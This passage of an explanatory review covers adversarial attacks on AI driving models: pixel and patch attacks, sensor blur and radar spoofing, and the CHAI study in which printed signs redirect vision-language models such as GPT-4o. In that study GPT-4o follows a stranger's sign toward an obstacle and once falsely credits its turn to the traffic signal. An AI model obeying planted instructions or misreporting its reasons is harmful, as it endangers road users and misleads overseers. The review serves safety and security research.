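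Both attacks could change each pixel value by up to a tenth of the full range, or about 25 brightness levels, which is more than six times the limit of 4/255 used in many laboratory studies. When the limit was about five levels, CAD lowered Dolphins' score by 4.4 points instead of 10.2. The main results compare these attacks with other attacks, not with random noise of the same strength, so some of the loss may come from generally poorer image quality. Individual scores also moved in odd ways. For example, a simple one-step attack raised Dolphins' score on questions about the weather from 51 to 72.

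### Simulated cars that respond

In a simulator, each wrong decision changes what the car's cameras record next, so errors can build up or fade. ADvLM and CAD both attacked LMDrive, a language-based driving model, in the CARLA simulator. ADvLM, again with full access, raised the measure of collisions with other vehicles from 0.83 to 2.95. CAD lowered the driving score from 49.3 to 40.0. Even without an attack, LMDrive completed only 59% of its routes on average in the CAD tests.

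Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, tested attacks by someone who knows nothing about the model's internals and cannot query it. They attacked TransFuser and InterFuser, which use transformers to combine camera and lidar data. They simulated three kinds of interference, affecting only the cameras: blur, which sound waves can cause by disturbing a camera's image stabilizer; colored stripes from electromagnetic signals; and a faint digital pattern meant to produce ghost objects.

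The driving score in these tests is the percentage of the route completed, reduced by a penalty for each violation. TransFuser scored 100 without interference, 0.13 with blur in every frame, 18 with blur in every fourth frame, and 36 with blur in every eleventh frame (about twice a second). InterFuser scored 74 without interference, and 1.5, 26 and 70 at the same three blur frequencies.

Stripes and ghost objects had erratic effects. The strongest stripes stopped TransFuser almost immediately when they were present in every frame, but left its score at 100 when they appeared in every fourth frame. InterFuser sometimes did better under attack. It normally drives cautiously and makes needless stops, so it ran out of time on the clean run, but it finished without a violation under some attacks. All these results come from one route of 1,130 meters, and each appears to be from a single drive.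 Many of the scores are 60 or 70, which a car receives for finishing the route with one collision with a vehicle or one red light violation, respectively. The effect of constant blur is too large to be explained by chance differences in traffic, but many of the smaller effects could be.

Blur also makes attacks harder to distinguish from ordinary faults. The attacker does not have to search for a pattern that exploits a particular model, and a loose camera mount could accidentally produce similar images. Training a driving model to handle blur would protect against both.

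*Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2026) instead describes an attack on the transformer itself. The attack, AFM, alters an image with a generative model, so the changes look smoother and more natural than ordinary adversarial noise. Zeng and colleagues call it a gray-box attack because it needs the gradients of the target's transformer module but not the rest of the model. An attacker could obtain those gradients if a carmaker had used a public vision encoder and left it unchanged.

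AFM was tested on TransFuser and SimLingo, a vision-language-action model built on an open vision-language model. An attack counted as a success if it led to a collision, took the car off the road or moved it too far from its lane. On stored images, AFM succeeded against SimLingo 87% of the time by day and 86% at night. Against TransFuser it succeeded 88% of the time in ordinary traffic and 69% in complex traffic.

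Zeng and colleagues' transfer tests only weakly support their conclusion that transformers give different driving models a shared vulnerability. Images made to attack SimLingo succeeded against TransFuser only 12.8% of the time. Images made to attack TransFuser succeeded against SimLingo 46.7% of the time, but all six attacks the team tried in that direction, including a simple change of colors, scored between 45% and 51%. SimLingo may just cope badly with many kinds of disturbance. An attacker can exploit the transformers in both models, but apparently has to prepare a separate attack for each.

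The team also let SimLingo drive ten simulated routes while altering one frame in every ten. Without an attack, it completed all ten.

| Attack on SimLingo | Success on stored daytime images (%) | Route completed in the simulator (%) | Drives in which the car got stuck (%) | Off-road rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many-step gradient attack (PGD) | 95 | 23 | 70 | 16 |
| AFM | 87 | 17 | 60 | 40 |
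| One-step gradient attack (FGSM) | 79 | 42 | 70 | 15 |
| DiffAttack, which uses a diffusion model | 60 | 5 | 70 | 19 |
| Color change (NCF) | 32 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The color change was the weakest attack on stored images, yet it kept the car from moving on every route. DiffAttack, the second weakest, stopped the car after 5% of the route. Success on stored images therefore did not reliably predict how an attack would affect driving. The attacks also differed in how dangerous their failures were. Leaving the road can kill someone within seconds, whereas a stationary car is a nuisance, or a hazard if it stops in traffic. By that standard, AFM was the most dangerous of the five attacks.

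AFM took almost seven seconds to alter one image, which is far too slow to keep up with a camera. Zeng and colleagues suggest that an attacker could prepare the patterns in advance and print them, but they did not test this.

### Small robots and a test vehicle

Wang, Zhang and colleagues used Dolphins to drive two kinds of small robot car on a model road. They attached printed CAD patches to a toy-sized stop sign and to another robot that served as an obstacle. The attacker had no access to Dolphins. The robots completed 13 of 18 runs without a collision when there were no patches, and 2 of 18 when there were.

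The drop is too large to be chance, but part of it may have come from the patch covering some of the sign, whatever its pattern. The experiment compared a patched sign only with a bare one. Testing a patch with a random pattern would have shown how much of the damage came from the optimized design. The patches also had no limit on how much they could change the pixels they covered, so anyone nearby would have noticed them.

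In the test closest to a real car, Zhang and colleagues used an experimental self-driving vehicle that took its commands from Dolphins. They told it to go straight, ten times with the ADvLM attack running and ten times without. It left its route in seven of the attacked runs and in none of the others. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%, but the attack clearly had an effect. The vehicle produced a warning and braked within half a second in only two of the seven cases.

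However, the researchers added the noise to the camera's images inside the system, so a real attacker would first have to break into the car's electronics or tamper with its camera. An attacker with that access might have simpler ways to make the car leave the road. The robot experiment used smaller vehicles, but its attack was more realistic because a printed patch requires no access to the car.

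### From a stop sign to cars on sale

The best-known physical attack is older than all of these. In 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and filmed it from a moving car. They knew the internals of the sign classifier they were attacking, and it labeled the stop sign a speed limit sign in 84.8% of the video frames and in every picture they took in the laboratory. The classifier was a small research network that processed the video and did not control the car, so the result did not show that a few stickers could send a self-driving car through an intersection, although many people took it as proof of that.

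In 2025, Ningfei Wang and colleagues tested whether such results hold for the sign recognition in commercially sold cars. Some published attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular commercial system. Most did not work on the commercial systems, and the overall success rate was far lower than people had expected from the academic papers.

A likely reason is that once a commercial system has detected a stop sign, it keeps the sign in memory until the car has passed it, even if later frames do not show it clearly. An attacker trying to hide the sign therefore has to succeed in nearly every frame of the approach. If frames were independent, stickers that work in 84.8% of them would work in ten frames in a row only 19% of the time. Neighboring frames are usually similar, so the real figure would be higher, but one good view of the sign may still defeat the attack.

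Memory could also help an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that is not there, because a brief false detection might persist for several seconds. A hallucinated sign could persist in the same way. A design that protects against missed signs can therefore make false detections last longer.

### Whether vision-language models resist attacks better

MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025), in *On the Natural Robustness of Vision-Language Models Against Visual Perception Attacks*, report a result that seems to contradict much of this. They trained six open vision-language models to recognize traffic signs, choose a steering direction and detect vehicles, and trained a conventional network for each task on the same data. They tested all the models with three attacks from earlier research, which use shadows on signs, dirty-looking patches on the road and camouflage patterns on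 vehicles. None of the models had been trained on attacked images.

| Task and attack | Conventional network, accuracy before and under attack (%) | Average of six vision-language models, before and under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, shadows | 94.9 → 55.8 | 95.2 → 82.5 |
| Steering direction, road patches | 90.9 → 50.5 | 95.3 → 87.5 |
| Vehicle detection, camouflage | 97.0 → 62.3 | 95.2 → 89.7 |

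The conventional networks lost 35 to 40 points, while the vision-language models lost an average of 8.7 points across the three tasks. The latter loss is slightly more than the "less than 8%" reported in the paper's abstract. MohajerAnsari and colleagues conclude that vision-language models are naturally robust.

However, the attacks came from research on conventional networks, and the paper reports none adapted to the vision-language models. In the earlier studies, the attacked networks were right only about 2% of the time. The conventional networks in the new comparison, which differ from those original targets, were right 50% to 62% of the time, and the vision-language models more than 80%. So the less a model resembled the original targets, the better it did. The studies used different data, so this pattern is only suggestive, but it is what one would expect if attacks simply work less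 well on designs they were not made for.

Adapted attacks have been far more damaging. Malik and colleagues reduced the caption score of LLaVA-1.5, which is closely related to two of the six models, almost to zero when they had full access to the model. In the CAD study, models that did better on ordinary images tended to lose more performance under attack, which is another reason to doubt natural robustness.

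The result could still be useful if a car ran a vision-language model alongside its usual detector. A shadow designed to fool the detector would often not fool both, and a disagreement between them would be a warning. One of the six models, NVILA, needed only 80 milliseconds per image, but it ran on a large data-center chip that would be impractical in a car. An attacker who knew about both models could also try to find a pattern that fools both. Until someone tries that, the study is stronger evidence for using two different designs than for the safety of either one.

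### Defenses tested on driving models

Wang, Zhang and colleagues tried eight defenses against CAD that did not involve retraining the model. The best was a network that removes noise from the image before the driving model receives it. It recovered about 80% of the driving score that LMDrive lost under attack, about half of what Dolphins lost and only 6% of what DriveLM lost. Adding safety advice to the prompt raised Dolphins' score by less than a point. One method of smoothing images lowered Dolphins' score from 34.7 to 26.1 because it removed details the model needed. The attacker did not know about these defenses, so even the modest gains may be smaller against an attacker who did.

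Sahu and colleagues built a detector that compares overlapping views from three cameras and checks each set of images against the previous one. On 4,450 test samples from a route it had not trained on, it correctly identified every clean sample and every example of the three attacks. It took a fraction of a millisecond per sample.

The detector's perfect score is less reassuring than it sounds, because it had trained on the same three attacks and the researchers did not test it against an attacker who knew about it. They argue that such an attacker would need very precise sound or radio signals. Their argument is plausible for blur and stripes but does not apply to digital patterns.

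False alarms are another problem. The defense raised none on 1,780 clean samples, but that result is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.17%. The simulated cameras recorded 20 frames a second, so that rate would mean a false alarm about every 30 seconds if frames were independent. Sahu and colleagues suggest that a car could respond to an alarm by coming to a safe stop. Without a much larger test, or a rule that requires several alarms in a row, this defense could itself cause phantom braking.

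InterFuser has a simpler kind of protection, a safety controller that limits what the network may do. Sahu and colleagues credit the controller for InterFuser's smaller performance losses under attack, but it also made the car drive too slowly to finish the route when nobody was attacking it.

### A sign that gives orders

All the attacks so far try to make a model misperceive the scene. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) uses ordinary readable signs that tell the vehicle what to do. The attacker cannot inspect the model's internals but can send it questions beforehand, and knows the model's task and standing instructions. The attack searches for wording and colors that make the model follow the sign in many different pictures of a scene.

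The team used two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and the open 8-billion-parameter InternVL2.5, in a driving setup modeled on DriveLM. They inserted the signs into street images, including some that had not been used in the search. On those new images, GPT-4o gave the command the attacker wanted 82% of the time with a sign and 2% without one. InternVL2.5 did so 51% of the time with a sign and 33% without one.

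InternVL gave the dangerous command in a third of cases with no attacker, and the sign raised that rate by only 18 percentage points. GPT-4o rarely made that mistake without the sign, but the sign raised its rate by 80 points. Burbano and colleagues think GPT-4o was easier to redirect because it reads text better. If they are right, an ability that makes a model more useful on the road also exposes it to this attack, and a low rate of ordinary error does not protect it. This fits the view that average-case and worst-case error are separate quantities.

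A sign's wording mattered more than its colors, but both affected whether the attack worked. A sign that had no effect on the model in one color scheme succeeded in another with the same text.

Burbano and colleagues then printed signs and photographed them with the camera of a small robot car. Another robot blocked the way, so the correct command was to stop. GPT-4o issued a command to proceed 88% of the time with the sign on the obstacle, 93% with the sign beside the path, and 4% without a sign. InternVL's rate rose from 17% without a sign to 54% with one on the obstacle and 42% with one beside the path. These figures count the models' commands for individual photographs, not crashes. The team also tested a vehicle that responded continuously, a simulated drone choosing between two roofs. It chose the dangerous roof in 92% of runs with a sign and in none without one.

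In its written explanation for the robot car, GPT-4o correctly described the robot in the way and the text of the sign, and noted that moving forward could cause a collision. It then recommended moving forward because the sign suggested that this was safe.

The model treated a stranger's sign as if it had the authority of a traffic sign. One could call its conclusion that the way was safe a hallucination, since the rest of its description contradicted it. But the model had not misperceived anything in the picture, so better perception would not have prevented the error, and a model could score perfectly on a test such as POPE and still make it.

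Other cases in the study are less clear-cut. In one street scene, GPT-4o braked for pedestrians until it saw a sign with an instruction to turn left. It then followed the sign and recommended the turn, but falsely attributed the decision to the traffic signal and the road markings. In another test, the model correctly read the lettering on a civilian car but wrongly concluded from it that the car was a police car. One method of attack can therefore produce a hallucination, a bad decision based on accurate perception, or a mixture of the two.

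Burbano and colleagues suggest filters, further training and provable defenses, but tested none of them. A car that obeyed only permanent road signs would be unsafe, because construction workers direct traffic with handheld signs. Accepting instructions only from verified sources works in a home with a few known users, but not on a street, where anyone may have a good reason to hold up a sign. The model would therefore have to judge whether an instruction makes sense in the situation. In the robot test, GPT-4o had the information it needed to do this but judged wrongly.

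### An echo from a car that is not there

Radar spoofing is almost the reverse case. A radar sends out a radio signal and calculates the distance to an object from the time t that the echo takes to return:

distance = c · t / 2

Radar measures distance by timing echoes that travel at the speed of light. An echo that returns after 0.2 microseconds means that something is 30 meters away. An attacker with a transmitter can send a signal that looks like such an echo, and the radar will report a car 30 meters ahead on an empty road. In 2024, researchers at Duke University demonstrated a system called MadRadar that could add false objects to a radar's output, hide real ones or change where they appear, without knowing the radar's settings in advance. Other researchers have fooled lidar with false laser returns.

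A real signal reached the radar's antenna, and the formula gave the right distance for it. Nothing in the calculation could show that the signal did not come from a car. If the planner then brakes, the passengers experience phantom braking even though no part of the software, including the planner, has malfunctioned.

The difference becomes clearer if one asks separately whether a report fits the sensor data and whether it fits the road.

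| Case | Did someone cause it? | Does the report fit the sensor data? | Does the report fit the road? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow reported as a pedestrian | No | No | No |
| Printed pattern reported as a pedestrian | Yes | No | No |
| GPT-4o follows the sign toward the obstacle | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Spoofed echo reported as a car | Yes | Yes | No |

Dividing failures into hallucinations and adversarial examples works for the first two rows, where the only difference is whether someone intended the error, but it works badly for the last two. In the sign case, the model's description is accurate but its decision is wrong, while in the radar case it makes a reasonable decision from false data. Adversarial training would not directly address either problem, because the model already reads the sign correctly, and training on one radar's data can't teach it to detect a perfect imitation of an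 echo.

Comparing sensors can help defend against spoofing, since a false radar echo does not put a car in the camera image, but the system needs a rule for which sensor to trust when they disagree. If the camera always overrides the radar, the car loses the radar's help in fog, when it needs it most. A second sensor is also not enough if the network has learned to rely on the first. When Sahu and colleagues blurred TransFuser's cameras but left its lidar working perfectly, its driving score was close to the lowest possible.

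### Attacks on public roads

Researchers staged all of these experiments, so the results do not show how often people attack automated cars in everyday traffic. Complaint records would not be a reliable source either. A driver whose car brakes for a printed pattern would report that it braked for nothing, and the pattern might be gone by the time anyone investigated. Burbano and colleagues point out that an attacker could show a sign on a removable display and delete the message afterward. Some successful attacks could therefore have been recorded as phantom braking, though there is no evidence of that.

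In the summer of 2023, activists in San Francisco who opposed robotaxis found that they could immobilize a Cruise or Waymo car by putting a traffic cone on its hood. This is the best-known deliberate interference with driverless cars in traffic, and it required no knowledge of neural networks. The cars correctly treated the cone as an obstacle.

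## What the difference means for testing and regulation

The relationship between hallucination and adversarial vulnerability matters to the people who approve driving models. If they are separate failures, a carmaker has to test for each, and a good result on one is little evidence about the other. If they are one weakness, a thorough test for either should reveal it. If only the effect on the vehicle matters, testers can ignore causes and count dangerous maneuvers. A long record of driving without crashes is the most familiar evidence of safety, and it is a useful case for comparing these positions.

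### What safe miles can prove

Suppose a failure has the same small probability p in every mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

This chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3. It follows that after n miles without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. To show that a failure is rarer than once in 100 million miles, a fleet has to drive 300 million miles without one. If the failure happens once, the requirement rises to about 474 million. The target is reasonable, since traffic in the United States kills a little more than one person per 100 million miles.

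Waymo has the largest published record of this kind. In September 2026, it reported that its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June. They had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. The 82% reduction amounts to 841 fewer crashes, which implies about 185 instead of about 1,026. These are Waymo's own figures, but an earlier analysis of 56.7 million miles, which Waymo says the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* accepted, gave similar results. It found 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians, compared with 93% in the latest figures.

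These figures are strong evidence about the consequences of average-case error. Hallucinations by Waymo's models in ordinary traffic rarely lead to injuries. The figures do not show how often the models hallucinate, because they leave out cases where a car brakes for a phantom object and hits nothing.

Even this record is too short for the target above. If a certain kind of failure had never occurred in those 270 million miles, the rule of three would only put its rate below about one per 90 million miles. The rule also assumes that the future resembles the past. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, so the record is weak evidence of how they would perform on a country road. The software changes too. Waymo's total grew by roughly 50 million miles between March and June. At that pace, a new version would need about a year and a half to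 collect 300 million miles of its own, and Waymo would probably have replaced it by then.

### Why an attacker is not in the sample

An attacker chooses which situation to create rather than drawing one at random from those miles. Suppose a fleet's test driving has shown that false reports of a pedestrian cause less than one crash per 100 million miles. Someone then designs a printed pattern that causes such a crash half the time, and copies spread until cars meet one every million miles on average. The pattern alone now causes a crash every two million miles, which is 50 times the limit established by the testing. The model has not changed, and the original calculation was correct for the roads before the pattern appeared.

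In general, if a share q of the miles contains an attack and a share s of the attacks succeeds, the new failure rate is roughly

R_new = (1 − q) · R_old + q · s

A record of safe miles limits how high R_old could be. It also limits how high the product q · s could have been in the past, because ordinary traffic already includes some pranks, such as traffic cones placed on hoods. But q can rise as fast as people can print patterns, and s can rise whenever someone finds a more effective one.

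Testers can estimate s only by attacking the model themselves. A successful attack proves that the model has a weakness. If 300 randomly chosen patterns made by one method all fail, the rule of three limits that method's success rate under those conditions to about 1%, but it gives no limit for untried methods. Randomized smoothing covers every method, but only for changes much smaller than a sticker.

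For testing purposes, hallucination and adversarial vulnerability are separate failures. Even if both come from the same weakness in a model, a low rate of one is not evidence of a low rate of the other, so a carmaker needs to test for both.

### When two sensors fail together

Redundancy is supposed to reduce the need for so many miles. Suppose a camera system and a lidar system each report a nonexistent pedestrian once in 10,000 frames. If their errors are independent, both make this error in the same frame with probability

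1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/100,000,000

At 20 frames a second, each system alone would err about every eight minutes, but both would err together only once in 58 days of continuous driving.

Whether a second sensor helps the car depends on how the car combines the two sensors' reports. If it brakes only when both report a pedestrian, it will rarely brake for a phantom, but it will miss a real pedestrian whenever either sensor does. If it brakes when either reports one, it will rarely miss a pedestrian, but it will brake for nearly twice as many phantoms as with one sensor. An attacker needs to defeat only one sensor to hide a person from the first design or to make the second stop for a phantom.

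The product is also only right for independent errors. The general formula is

P(both err) = P(camera errs) · P(lidar errs, given that the camera errs)

and three things can make the last term much larger than one in 10,000.

Weather is the most obvious cause of shared errors. Suppose each system errs in one frame in 10,000, one frame in 1,000 is foggy, and half of each system's errors occur in fog. Each system then errs in 5% of foggy frames. Even if their errors within the fog are independent, both err in 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.001 of all frames, or one in 400,000. That is 250 times as often as multiplying their overall error rates would suggest, and at 20 frames a second it happens about every five and a half hours.

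Shared training data can also make the two systems err together, even without fog. If people labeled the lidar recordings by looking at the camera images, both networks may have learned the same mistakes. If the lidar system always shares just 1% of the camera system's errors, the two will err together at least once in a million frames.

An attacker who targets both sensors does the most damage, because the last term can approach 1. Attacking both is harder than attacking the camera alone, since an object that fools a camera will often produce normal lidar readings. But how much harder has to be measured and can't be calculated by multiplying two accident rates.

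Remote backup staff can also be overwhelmed when many cars need help for the same reason. *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (Slotkin, 2026) describes an example from December 2025, when a fire at a San Francisco substation darkened traffic signals across a third of the city. Waymo's cars treated the dead signals as four-way stops and sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation. There were enough staff for scattered requests but not for so many at once, and cars stood still at dark intersections. None crashed, and Waymo counted more than 7,000 dark intersections that its cars got through. But someone who found a sign that made every passing car ask for help might deliberately overload the same staff.

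### A check that ignores the cause

A check placed after perception can help against both failures because it tests the car's planned action, whatever caused it. Waymo's validation layer, for example, can reject a path onto the sidewalk whether the model hallucinated a lane there or followed a stranger's sign. A simple rule against driving into a detected obstacle would have blocked GPT-4o's command to proceed in the robot experiment by Burbano and colleagues.

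The same check would not stop a car from braking for a phantom pedestrian, since braking is legal and physically possible, but it could make the braking less dangerous. At 50 kilometers an hour, a car that brakes gently, at 3 meters per second squared, needs about 32 meters to stop. If the camera reports a pedestrian 40 meters ahead and no other sensor does, the car can start braking gently and release the brakes if the report disappears. This gives the driver behind more time to react, whether a shadow or a sticker caused the report. At 20 meters, gentle braking would not stop the car in time, so it must brake hard.

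These checks are the best practical argument for the view that only the effect counts, but they have limits. A rule against hitting detected obstacles is useless if no sensor detects the obstacle, and an attacker who knows the rules can look for a harmful maneuver they allow.

### Where the standards draw the line

Existing standards mostly treat the failures as separate. The ISO standards are voluntary, but manufacturers use them to show they have followed good practice.

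ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm from a car in which nothing has broken. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a short circuit or a programming error. A network that hallucinates a pedestrian, for example by mistaking a shadow for a person, clearly falls under ISO 21448, because it has no fault in that sense and runs as its engineers built it. The standard's term for this kind of shortcoming is a functional insufficiency, and a circumstance that exposes it, such as low sun, is a triggering condition. Manufacturers are to search for triggering conditions, reduce the risk from the known ones, and gather evidence that the remaining risk from unknown ones is acceptably low.

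NHTSA, the US highway safety agency, also used the term "functional insufficiency" in a July 2026 letter to developers of driverless cars, quoted by Holland & Knight (2026). It applied the term to a pattern of cars driving into emergency scenes or failing to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones, and said the pattern was not a rare exception.

Under ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard from 2021, engineers list what an attacker might want to harm, work out possible attack paths, and rate each by its impact and feasibility. Feasibility can depend on the time, expertise, equipment and inside knowledge an attack requires. These ratings suit attacks better than a failure rate does, because nobody can know how often people will attempt one.

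*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), makes cybersecurity a condition of vehicle approval in the countries that apply it, including those of the European Union. Manufacturers need a certified system for managing cyber risks from a vehicle type's development until the last car of that type is off the road. Before approval, they must assess the risks to each type and test its protections. The approval authority then runs its own tests on a vehicle, concentrating on the highest risks. Manufacturers must also monitor cars in use and record data that can help investigators analyze attempted attacks. These records could also help explain phantom braking if they include the camera footage.

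It is less clear which rules cover a printed pattern on a signpost. ISO 21448 leaves cybersecurity threats to other standards, but it covers the car's surroundings, which include signposts. Regulation 155 defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". Read narrowly, this excludes a printed pattern, which never touches the car's electronics. But the regulation also defines a threat as any potential cause of an unwanted incident that may result in harm, which is broad enough to include one. A false radar echo fits the definition of cybersecurity more easily, since the attacker sends a signal into a component.

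A manufacturer could reasonably assign the sticker attack to either its safety process or its security process. The danger is that each team leaves it to the other, the safety team because someone did it deliberately and the security team because nobody broke into anything.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, partly closes this gap. It covers AI in road vehicles and starts from insufficient or wrong output that could lead to harm. Manufacturers are to set safety requirements for the AI component, show that the training and test data suit those requirements, argue from evidence that the component meets them, and keep monitoring it in use. The shadow and the sticker both lead to wrong output, so the same argument can cover both. But ISO/PAS 8800 is a specification, which ISO can publish faster than a full standard, and it does not replace the analysis of attackers in ISO/SAE 21434.

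### The new UN rules

On June 24, 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted its first worldwide rules for fully automated driving, in two versions with the same technical content. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognize one another's approvals. The other version is a global technical regulation under a 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, China and Canada but does not provide for mutual recognition. An official told AFP, in a report carried by CTV News, that the rules should enter into force in January 2027.

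The rules contain few fixed tests. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative explained that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management system, monitoring of cars in use, and a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. A manufacturer has to show that its system poses no unreasonable risk.

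AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a vehicle security company, describes the benchmark as a competent human driver who prevents reasonably foreseeable and preventable injuries. This could matter a good deal for attacks, because a competent driver would not mistake a printed pattern for a pedestrian or drive into an obstacle because a stranger's sign said to. A car that does so falls short of the benchmark, whether or not an attacker caused the mistake. After years of published attacks, it would be hard for a manufacturer to argue that the method was unforeseeable, even if the particular pattern was.

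AUTOCRYPT adds that the rules make cybersecurity a duty throughout a car's life and are consistent with Regulation 155. The details are not settled. The UN cybersecurity group's tasks, according to GlobalAutoRegs, include reviewing how security provisions apply to the new global regulation.

The rules do not cover assisted driving, so they would not have applied to the Teslas and Hondas in the phantom braking complaints.

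### US rules in late 2026

The United States voted for the global regulation, but the vote did not make it US law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country is expected to begin a process for adopting all or part of such a regulation, and may give written notice if it cannot.

As of early December 2026, no federal standard sets a minimum level of competence for automated driving. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) reports that the agency began work on one in March. According to Fischer's *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (2026), the national strategy of September 3 creates no binding obligations, and the agency was then still preparing the advance notice that precedes a proposed rule. In the meantime, NHTSA relies on investigations, recalls and mandatory crash reports. Between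 June and December 2025, it received reports of 517 crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving driver assistance.

US law requires the future standard to be objective. According to the official abstract, published by OMB, the White House budget office, its tests of driving skills would be "objective, practicable, and repeatable". Such tests work for some hallucinations, because a tester can drive every car past the same shadow at the same speed and count how often it brakes. They work less well for attacks, because a pattern made for one model often fails on another. A carmaker could also train its model on a shared test pattern and leave it vulnerable to others. Regulators could instead fix the procedure for finding a pattern, the size of the sticker and the number of attempts. The test would then be repeatable even though the pattern differed from car to car.

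The federal standard for automatic emergency braking, which also covers ordinary cars, includes two tests for false activation. The car must not brake hard for a steel plate in the road or while passing between two parked cars. These are sensible tests of phantom braking, but two fixed scenes cannot represent all the shadows and signposts a car will meet. Most manufacturers also have until September 2029 to comply, and on November 24 NHTSA proposed extending that deadline to September 2031, as reported by Jacob (2026) in *NHTSA Proposes Delaying Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking Requirements Until 2031*.

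Congress has considered a broader approach for driverless trucks. A bill introduced in May 2026 would require manufacturers to submit a safety case containing both a hazard analysis and a cybersecurity plan, according to FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework*. Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced the bill that month by 62 votes to 2. The Department of Transportation would have two years to write the standard.

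### One process or two

One reason to keep safety and security testing separate is that they need different evidence. Safety engineers want large, representative samples, while security engineers look for the least typical case they can find. If a team had to combine the results into a single score, millions of uneventful miles might outweigh one successful attack. A safety finding can remain valid until the car or its surroundings change, but a newly published attack method can make a security finding outdated overnight. Security teams also have reason to keep an unrepaired weakness secret, whereas safety teams benefit from telling other companies about dangerous situations.

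The case for combining the two processes is that both teams work on the same model, and fixing one failure can affect the other. Adversarial training can make descriptions of ordinary images worse, and letting the model abstain can give an attacker an easy way to stop the car. If each team approves its own changes, both may miss how the changes interact. Separate processes also make it more likely that neither team tests for a printed sticker.

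A company can make decisions about the two kinds of failure together and still test for them separately. It can keep one list of dangerous maneuvers, such as hard braking on an empty road, and ask its safety and security teams how their kind of failure could cause each one. The safety team would estimate how often each maneuver happens in ordinary traffic, and the security team would report how much effort it took to cause it on purpose. Both would repeat their tests after any significant change to the model, including one made only for the other team's benefit. This costs more than two independent processes, mainly because of the repeated tests. The cost seems justified for a model that controls a car, since neither team can tell from its own results whether it has made the other's problem worse.
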